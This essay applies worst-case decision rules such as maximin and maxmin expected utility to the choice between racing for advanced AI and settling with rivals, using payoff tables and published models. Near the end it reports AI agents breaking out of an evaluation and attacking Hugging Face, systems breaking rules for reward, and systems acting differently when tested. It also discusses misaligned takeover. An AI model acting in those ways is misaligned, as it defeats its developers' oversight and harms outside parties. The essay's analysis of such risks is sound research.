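# Worst-case decision rules when both racing for advanced AI and settling with rivals could end in catastrophe

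## The choice between racing and settling, and the rules that judge options by their worst case

A worst-case decision rule is a way to choose between options by comparing how badly each could turn out. People use such rules when the stakes are high and nobody can provide trustworthy probabilities, as in the competition to build advanced AI. In the simplest picture, a state or company in this competition can either race, which means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to get there before its rivals, or enter a settlement, which is an agreement among rivals to restrain development and share the benefits.

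Racing and settling may each end in catastrophe. Racing may lead to a misalignment catastrophe, meaning permanent, civilisation-wide harm from an AI system that its developers cannot control. Settling may lead to betrayal, in which a rival secretly or openly breaks the agreement and leaves the party that kept it at the rival's mercy. Caution favours settling for someone who fears only misaligned AI, and racing for someone who fears only a cheating rival. It may give no answer to someone who fears both, hence the objection that precaution "cuts both ways".

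### Racing and settling in practice

Companies and governments were arguing about this choice in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Leaders of rival American firms soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need.

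Fudenberg and Koh also ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. If the hazard is high, restraint is the only equilibrium, and at levels in between, either can be one. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that starts racing can then build a larger lead before the other responds. A party that betrays a settlement could gain a larger lead in the same way if it can hide its progress.

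The United States and China discussed AI but reached no settlement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

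Proposals for a full settlement exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text of an example agreement and lists its costs: the United States would give up its technological lead, and verification might leak sensitive information. Those two costs also indicate how exposed a party might be if the other side cheated. The paper defends the agreement on the grounds that racing is even riskier.

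Safety aside, a cautious actor may want a settlement because half of a much larger total is nearly as good as most of it. In a talk titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technology researcher Eric Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He answered that cooperation would then be the safer way to be reliably better off. A later essay of the same name adds a logarithmic measure of utility, on which every doubling of wealth counts the same. On that measure, a party that starts with half of today's resources would gain about 92% as much utility from half of the thousandfold total as from 90% of it (a figure calculated from the essay's assumptions, not stated in it). The essay grants that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and it defers the deeper security questions. Both matter here because a rival that breaks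 a settlement may want power more than wealth.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

An ordinary expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Economists and philosophers speak of risk when the decision maker has those probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight and also called ambiguity, the decision maker knows the possible outcomes but cannot give them reliable single probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes this from ignorance, where people cannot even list the outcomes, and adds a case between risk and uncertainty, "bounded uncertainty", where they know only that a probability lies within some range. A range from 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty, and a range from 1.99% to 2% is close to risk.

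*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI laboratories, draws on widely differing estimates of the danger from AI. The AI Futures Project puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since the 75% figure is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, unlike the 25% figure. Even so, a government has no agreed number for the danger of racing, and none of these estimates covers the chance that a rival would break a settlement.

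One old remedy is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, because someone with no information about the probabilities has no more reason to think them equal than unequal. Another response is to consider several probability assignments at once. A prior assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and the set of priors (or ambiguity set) contains all the priors that a decision maker treats as admissible. Often the decision maker starts from a reference prior, a single best estimate, and adds other priors near it to form the set.

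### Maximin

Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it in 1950 as a reasonable solution when the experimenter has no prior distribution. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) explains that Wald called the principle "minimax" because he measured losses rather than gains, and minimizing the largest loss is equivalent to maximizing the smallest gain.

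Maximin requires very little information, since the decision maker has to rank the outcomes from better to worse but need not say by how much they differ. Using so little information is also the rule's weakness. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the scenario, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because 6 is more than 5, even if the scenario with the 5 has a probability of only 1%.

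Defenders therefore limit the rule to special circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, named three conditions that make it plausible, and Sunstein restates them: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the rejected options. Drexler's argument would help the AI case meet these conditions, since an actor who is sure of a large share of a vastly richer world has little reason to gamble for more. But no one can be sure of that share under a settlement that a rival can break.

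Racing and settling may tie under maximin. If the decision maker considers a misalignment catastrophe and betrayal equally bad, the two options have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. If one catastrophe is even slightly worse, a decision maker following maximin must reject the option that could lead to it, however unlikely that catastrophe is.

### Maxmin expected utility

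Maxmin expected utility keeps the pessimism of maximin but lets in whatever probabilistic information the decision maker has. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out the rule in a working paper, and the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 became the standard reference. Each option receives its lowest expected utility over the set of priors, and the decision maker picks the option for which this lowest value is highest:

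$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(a)]$$

Here $a$ is an option, $u$ measures how good its outcomes are, $C$ is the set of priors, and $E_p$ is the expected value under the prior $p$. If $C$ contains a single prior, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If $C$ contains every possible prior, including those that make the worst state certain, it becomes maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black or red balls in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball, people typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain this. If black were less likely than one half, red would be more likely, and a bet on red should look better than any bet on the known urn.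 A set of priors does explain the preference. If someone admits every share of black balls from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn has a worst-case winning chance of 30%, against 50% for the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler give the rule formal support by proving that a person's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when the formula above represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) A sixth axiom, that the person prefers at least one option to another, makes the set unique. Three of the first five axioms are common in decision theory: the person can rank all options consistently, small enough changes in the odds do not overturn a strict preference, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

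The other two axioms, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, are the distinctive ones. Under certainty-independence, mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. The classical axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option, and Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because an uncertain third option might hedge one option but not the other. Under uncertainty aversion, if someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn example, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide between black and red has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The mixture removes the ambiguity, and under the axiom nobody should dislike that.

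The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the rule. None of this proves that a government ought to follow it, because a critic can reject the axioms, particularly uncertainty aversion. The theorem also doesn't determine which priors belong in the set when the question is AI.

### The two-prior example

No published work appears to apply maxmin expected utility directly to the choice between racing and settling. The example below takes the rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler, but its payoffs and probabilities are invented for illustration.

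Suppose a safe win in the race is worth 1, a settlement that everyone keeps is worth 0.9, and catastrophe on either path is worth 0. The 0.9 reflects Drexler's view that a guaranteed share is nearly as good as victory. The decision maker allows two priors. Under prior A, the chance of catastrophe is 40% with racing and 10% with settlement. Under prior B, it is 10% with racing and 30% with settlement.

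| | Prior A | Prior B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Settlement | 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.63 |

A decision maker who follows maxmin expected utility settles, because the lowest expected utility is 0.63 for settling and 0.60 for racing. Plain maximin ranks the two options equally, because it ignores probabilities and the worst outcome of each option has a utility of 0.

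The margin is small, and other reasonable rules give different answers. Someone would settle if they believed only Prior A and race if they believed only Prior B. The unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior in the set, doesn't rank the two options. Someone who gave the priors equal weight and maximised expected utility would race, by 0.75 to 0.72. The averaged prior has a 25% chance of catastrophe under racing and 20% under settlement, and someone could easily use it as their reference prior.

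The maxmin choice differs from the averaged one because maxmin evaluates each option under the prior that is worst for it, which is Prior A for racing and Prior B for settlement. The decision maker in effect compares a 40% chance of a misalignment catastrophe with a 30% chance of betrayal, although neither prior contains both figures. The theorem requires a convex set, so the set must also include all the weighted averages of A and B. Adding them doesn't change either option's worst case, because an option's expected utility under an average lies between its values under A and B.

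With only two outcomes per option, the calculation has a simpler form. Call the highest probability that any prior in the set gives to an event its upper probability. Write $\bar{p}_R$ for the upper probability of catastrophe under racing and $\bar{p}_S$ for the one under settlement. Since catastrophe is worth 0, the lowest expected utility of each option is the value of success times the smallest chance of success, and the decision maker settles when

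$$0.9 \times (1 - \bar{p}_S) > 1 \times (1 - \bar{p}_R)$$

The rule therefore compares the two upper probabilities, weighted by what success is worth. The two reassuring 10% chances in the example do not affect the result. With $\bar{p}_R$ at 40%, the rule favours settling as long as $\bar{p}_S$ is below one third, so adding a single prior with a 35% chance of betrayal would reverse the verdict. The rule would also favour racing under the original priors if a kept settlement were worth less than about 0.86 instead of 0.9.

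Uncertainty aversion can favor leaving the choice to a lottery. A lottery with a 3/8 chance of racing and a 5/8 chance of settling is worth about 0.73 under both Prior A and Prior B, so it beats both pure options in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework. The example keeps to the pure options because a government is unlikely to choose its AI policy by lottery, and real half-measures, such as partial restraint, would bring payoffs and dangers of their own.

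### What the example leaves out

The largest simplification is that racing can end in only two ways, since a state that races may also lose to a hostile rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing and pausing with three outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss in which the rival gains supremacy, and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. In the two-prior example, moving ten percentage points of Prior A from the safe win to a safe loss worth 0.2 would lower the value of racing under that prior from 0.60 to 0.52. The shortcut through upper probabilities would then no longer work in general, because the minimum would depend on how each prior divides its weight between safe loss and catastrophe.

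How much this matters depends on how bad defeat is. Roussel and colleagues vary the winner's advantage from none to winner-takes-all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If not, losing the race and being betrayed are both less bad, and the value of 0 for betrayal is too low.

Giving both catastrophes the value 0 is a strong assumption. An uncontrolled AI system threatens both the developer and the rival, as Roussel and colleagues stress, whereas a rival that betrays a settlement survives. Many people would rank the uncontrolled system as worse, though a government that cares only about its own survival and independence might see no difference. If betrayal were worth 0.1, the lowest value of settlement would rise from 0.63 to 0.66, and plain maximin would favour settling instead of producing a tie.

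The example also treats betrayal as the only danger of a settlement, although AI may still be unsafe under restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule for all laboratories lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%. A fuller version of the example would add this remaining risk to the chance of betrayal.

Finally, a prior gives the rival's conduct a fixed probability whatever the decision maker does, but rivals respond to each other. In one region of the model by Roussel and colleagues, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, yet each may still race out of fear that the other will. The chance of betrayal then depends partly on what each side expects of the other and partly on the terms of the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises one such term in *AI 2040*, which lets a rival use kill switches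 to destroy computing capacity built since the deal if the deal breaks down. A party that expects to lose those machines has less to gain from cheating, so a prior should assign a different probability of betrayal to a settlement with such switches than to one without them.

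## The case that worst-case reasoning favours settlement

The two-prior example gives a misalignment catastrophe and betrayal the same value, zero. People who think that caution favours settling usually consider the misalignment catastrophe worse, because winning the race offers no protection from an AI system that nobody can control. A party whose rival breaks a settlement is in a bad position but can still respond. It may notice the breach early and resume its own development, steal the rival's model, or sabotage the rival's project. Even if these responses fail, its people may live on under foreign dominance, which could one day end. Settling then has the less severe worst outcome, so maximin favours it.

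One problem with this argument is that a rival that breaks the settlement is itself racing and may lose control of what it builds. Settling then has the same worst outcome as racing, so maximin, which ignores probabilities, again ranks the two equally. A defender of settlement can reply that monitoring would expose a breach before the rival got that far. Or they can replace strict maximin with maxmin expected utility, which takes into account that a settlement makes the shared catastrophe less likely.

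### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Anyone making this argument must also justify using a worst-case rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is plausible under four conditions. Rawls had already named the first three: the probabilities are unknown, the decision maker cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. The fourth is that the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

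Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks disputes about precaution and climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. Much the same is true of disputes about AI.

The first condition holds fairly well, since published estimates of the danger range from about 5% to 75% and don't cover betrayal. But the estimates have some value, and anyone who trusts them a little has a reason to prefer maxmin expected utility, which can use them.

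The second condition, caring little for extra gains, is the most contested. Drexler's argument about a vastly richer world supports it. But a government that wants supremacy for its own sake does care about extra gains, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that some governments want this. If advanced AI could cure diseases, people who would die in the meantime also have a lot to lose from a slower path. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition in terms of incommensurable values, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Anyone who puts extinction in that class meets the condition, however much they want to win. But they may put permanent subjugation in the same class, and then Aldred's reading supports neither option.

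Racing meets the third condition if it can end in extinction. But the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable, and a settlement that can be broken guarantees a party only what it would have left after being betrayed. People have long disagreed about whether that kind of minimum is acceptable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, recall that the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the atmosphere and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite ranking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

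The philosopher David Resnik offers a usable test for the fourth condition. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based on considerations such as coherence, analogy or precedent, even if it is very improbable. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence passes any such test, and asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Their answer removes an argument against taking the threat seriously, but positive evidence for the threat has to come from elsewhere.

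Philosophers have also attacked the conditions as a whole. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a loose collection of practices from navigation matches them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) accepts worst-case arguments but bases them on aversion to risk rather than aversion to ambiguity. If that is right, the first condition matters much less. Someone could give extra weight to the worst outcomes of racing even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, so better forecasts would not remove the case for settlement.

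### Why the winner may lose too

Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions of the case for racing and argue that these make racing extremely dangerous for the state that races. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about survival.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its own existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack, and think none of them supports racing. The rival might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to race against it. The project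 might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something that needs so much energy and construction. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that can overpower every army can also overpower the state that built it. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast jump in capability, because a slower rise would give others time to catch up or intervene. Control methods are least likely to keep pace with such a jump. Finally, even a controlled system would give a handful of people enormous power inside their own country, and Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that an American project would claim to defend.

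The argument is conditional, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Anyone who denies that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage can reject the argument, but they also give up the main reason to race. The war step seems weaker to me than the others in one respect, which Rendall and colleagues point out.

Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. But an attack probably becomes much more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself rapidly.

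*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists five catastrophic risks of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The risks are takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that obey their users. Solving technical alignment removes only the first. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time and openness, and a race reduces both. A worst-case chooser's upper probability of catastrophe under racing therefore has to cover all five. A settlement would not remove them all either, so only the reduction in risk counts in its favour.

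A race also weakens safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range that developers know how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is about to leave that range. These tests are of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with the systems at each level before more dangerous ones replace them.

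The same paper gives reasons to think a betrayed party could recover, although it offers them to show that winning is worth less than racers suppose. A lead of one generation of AI may not be enough to dominate anyone. AI companies have security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, so a capable state could steal a leader's model or sabotage its data centres. A very fast jump in capability would leave less time for theft or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a jump also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. That is a reason not to race, but it does not help a party that has kept a settlement, because the rival's accident would kill its people too.

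### What the payoff tables imply

Both papers summarise their arguments in payoff tables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' own view of the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race because of its risks, lower the payoff for racing alone because victory may not bring domination, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation has its own benefits.

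| Payoff to one side | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Against racing to AGI*, racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows describe a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Both papers conclude that rivals should work on trust and verification, since neither rival has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to comply.

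Racing is nevertheless the maximin choice in every row, because its worst result is 1 or 2, while the worst result of holding back is 0. (Neither paper applies maximin; this and the next calculation use their payoffs.) Changing the numbers without changing their order would not alter this result, because maximin depends only on the order. These two arguments against racing therefore support settlement for a party that has some trust in its rival, but by themselves they do not support it for a party that looks only at the worst case.

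Maxmin expected utility is more favourable to settlement. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a party holds back if the lowest probability it considers possible for its rival holding back is at least 1/9. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, the threshold is 1/3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond the order, so these fractions are only illustrations. They are consistent with Katzke and Futerman's claim that far from perfect verification could be good enough, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a mutual race.

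A mutual race may be worse than holding back alone, in which case maximin would favour holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set the point aside. But a state may not rank the outcomes this way. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, they build it.

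Suppose instead that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Not building then means a 2% chance of an uncontrolled system and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, against a 10% chance of an uncontrolled system if America builds. Holding back is now better if loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. (The 2.25 is a calculation from their example, with the added assumption about China.)

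A remaining worry is that the rival will race whatever anyone does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if that were certain, but they think it never is. They also think that racing makes the rival more likely to race, by convincing it that it has no choice. Rendall and colleagues add that, at least in public, China has not obviously behaved as if it were racing to superintelligence.

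### A model of when pausing pays

Roussel and colleagues put a number on how much worse than defeat a catastrophe must be. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Five quantities matter:

- the capability gap, $\Delta$, which is the leading state's head start;
- the winner's advantage, $W$, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
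- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, $\sigma$;
- the safety level, $s$, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected utility of state $i$ against state $j$ is

$$EU_i = P(i \text{ wins})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + P(i \text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C]$$

The first bracket covers a win, which may be safe or catastrophic. The second covers a defeat, after which the state's safety depends on how careful its rival was. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^B$, where $B=(1-s)/\sigma$.

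Depending on these quantities, the states find themselves in one of four strategic worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does, because catastrophe would cost so much.
- In Preemption, both race. This is most common when the states are neck and neck.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind races, hoping to overtake it.

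When rivals are equal ($\Delta=0$), the winner takes all ($W=1$) and uncertainty is low ($\sigma=0.1$), the boost is 1.5. The thresholds below are calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its win is safe only 85% of the time. Racing is then worth about $0.69-0.12C$, and pausing is at least as good if

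$$C \ge \frac{1-e^{-B}}{2(1-s)}-1 \approx 1.59$$

Against a racing rival, pausing is the better reply only if

$$C \ge \frac{s(e^{B}-1)}{2(1-s)}-1 \approx 8.86$$

The second threshold is so much higher because a lone pause removes little of the danger. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and the chance of a safe win from 42.5% to about 18%. Between the two thresholds, the states are in the Trust world. Since defeat is worth 0 here, a $C$ of 8.86 means that the loss from defeat to catastrophe is 8.86 times as large as the gain from defeat to victory. Someone who sees extinction as the loss of all future generations may find that figure low. A government that considers defeat as bad as destruction has a $C$ of 0 and races in both cases.

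The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Equal rivals | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage ($W=0.7$) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty ($\sigma=0.2$) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 5% catastrophe risk for a racing winner | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 25% catastrophe risk for a racing winner | 0.84 | 15.77 |

In the last two rows, a higher risk of catastrophe makes it easier to pause alongside a pausing rival but harder to pause against a racing one. This is because recklessness makes developers faster in the model, so a more dangerous rival is also a faster one. Whether real developers gain that much speed by neglecting safety is an open question.

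Roussel and colleagues use ordinary expected utility, but their model can easily be adapted to maxmin expected utility. Suppose a state cannot rule out any probability, from 0 to 100%, that its rival will race. Both of its options do worst if the rival certainly races, so the state pauses only if $C$ is at least 8.86. If monitoring and penalties let it rule out any probability above 30%, the figure for betrayal in Prior B, the threshold falls to about 2.2. With a limit of 50%, it is about 2.9. The case for settlement depends heavily on the highest probability of betrayal that the state considers possible, even for someone who thinks misaligned AI is the worse outcome.

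A mutual pause in the model is also a poor sort of settlement, because one state still wins everything in the end, though more safely. If the two states shared the benefits and each valued its share at 0.9, as in the two-prior example, keeping the deal would always be better than racing against a rival that kept it, which is worth at most 0.69. A state following maxmin expected utility would then settle even with $C$ at 0, as long as it could rule out any probability of betrayal above about 46%. This is probably the model's strongest result in favour of settlement, and it comes from sharing the gains rather than from fear of extinction.

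Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model has limits. It includes only two states, each state chooses only once, and the race stops when one succeeds. It also assumes that a state that pauses faces no risk from its own AI, which makes pausing look safer than it is.

### How likely is a misalignment catastrophe?

Roussel and colleagues chose the model's 15% as an estimate of the tail risk, based on surveys, though no survey produced that number. The largest survey questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51.4% of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control, while median forecasts for extinction itself were often around 5%. An older survey found a combined 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. The paper notes that the surveys involve a lot of model uncertainty.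 Its 15% is a reasonable judgement, but a critic could defend 5% or 30% from the same data.

Rendall and colleagues also report that 40% of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, since people may notice it and stop it. The answers are now three years old and predate the systems and incidents of 2026.

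In the most striking of those incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

The incident strongly supports Gardiner's fourth condition, because it is a precedent for AI agents escaping their confinement and doing something their developer did not want. It is much less useful for estimating a probability. Breaking rules for a reward is very different from seeking lasting power, and people discovered what had happened and responded. A more capable system might be harder to catch, especially as current ones can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

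Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks later that year. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is proven safe. Amodei's appeal in September 2026 and the scientists' open letter continued the trend. Amodei's appeal carries some weight as evidence because he runs a company that would have to slow down.

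But none of this shows that any government's $C$ has passed 1.59. Signing shows that someone is concerned, but not how they would trade extinction against defeat. The Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation, as a state in the Preemption world would.

### The dispute over the estimates

Sceptics can reject nearly every number here. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, survey respondents have no record of forecasting one successfully, and the incidents so far have done limited harm. Some researchers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover and adopt good values. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it too weak to justify great confidence on either side of the question of whether power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large existential risk.

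Rendall and colleagues reply that, given what is at stake, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if fears of it are probably unfounded. This reply can be made precise using maxmin expected utility, a worst-case rule. Under this rule, the defender of settlement needs to show only that a high estimate of the risk belongs in the set of priors, not that it is correct. Hadshar's conclusion supports including such an estimate, because someone who cannot confidently rule out a large risk has no good reason to exclude every prior on which the risk is large.

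The probability of catastrophe needed to favour settlement again depends on how bad the catastrophe is. In the two-prior example, settling has a lowest expected utility of 0.63. If betrayal is still worth 0 and a misalignment catastrophe is worth $-C$, racing's lowest expected utility falls below 0.63 once the upper probability of that catastrophe exceeds $0.37/(1+C)$. With $C$ at 0, this threshold is 37%, well above the survey medians. It drops to about 9% when $C$ is 3. A sceptic who admits no prior above 5% would still settle if $C$ were greater than 6.4, though $C$ would have to be somewhat higher after allowing for the chance that a rival who breaks the deal also loses control.

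## The case that worst-case reasoning favours racing

A party that keeps a settlement while its rival cheats could suffer either catastrophe. If the rival builds advanced AI and keeps control of it, the rival may subjugate the party that kept its word, perhaps permanently. If the rival loses control, everyone suffers the misalignment catastrophe, including the party that held back to avoid it. A party that races also risks misalignment, but it has a chance of winning and some say over how carefully developers build the winning system.

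In this form, the argument requires only that one party's restraint does little to prevent extinction, not that subjugation is worse than extinction. Someone who considers a misalignment catastrophe by far the worst outcome could still conclude that holding back alone gives up a great deal for very little added safety.

It's debatable how bad betrayal would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon would be enormously complex, nobody could test it in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. A nuclear power that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion. This offers some reassurance to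 the United States and China, but not to a company or a state without nuclear weapons. Fearon also expects that AGI could help people subvert whole societies, which nuclear weapons would do little to prevent.

### Who makes the argument, and against what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known advocates of racing. Roussel and colleagues cite his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* for the view that each state has an incentive to keep developing AI even if all of them would be better off pausing together. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), Aschenbrenner also treats rigorous safety testing as an "alignment tax" that the United States cannot accept while competing with China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes Hunter Ash's claim that "winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

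In October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied to the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote the think tank as saying that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

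American officials made similar points in 2026. Bessent told a New York audience that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

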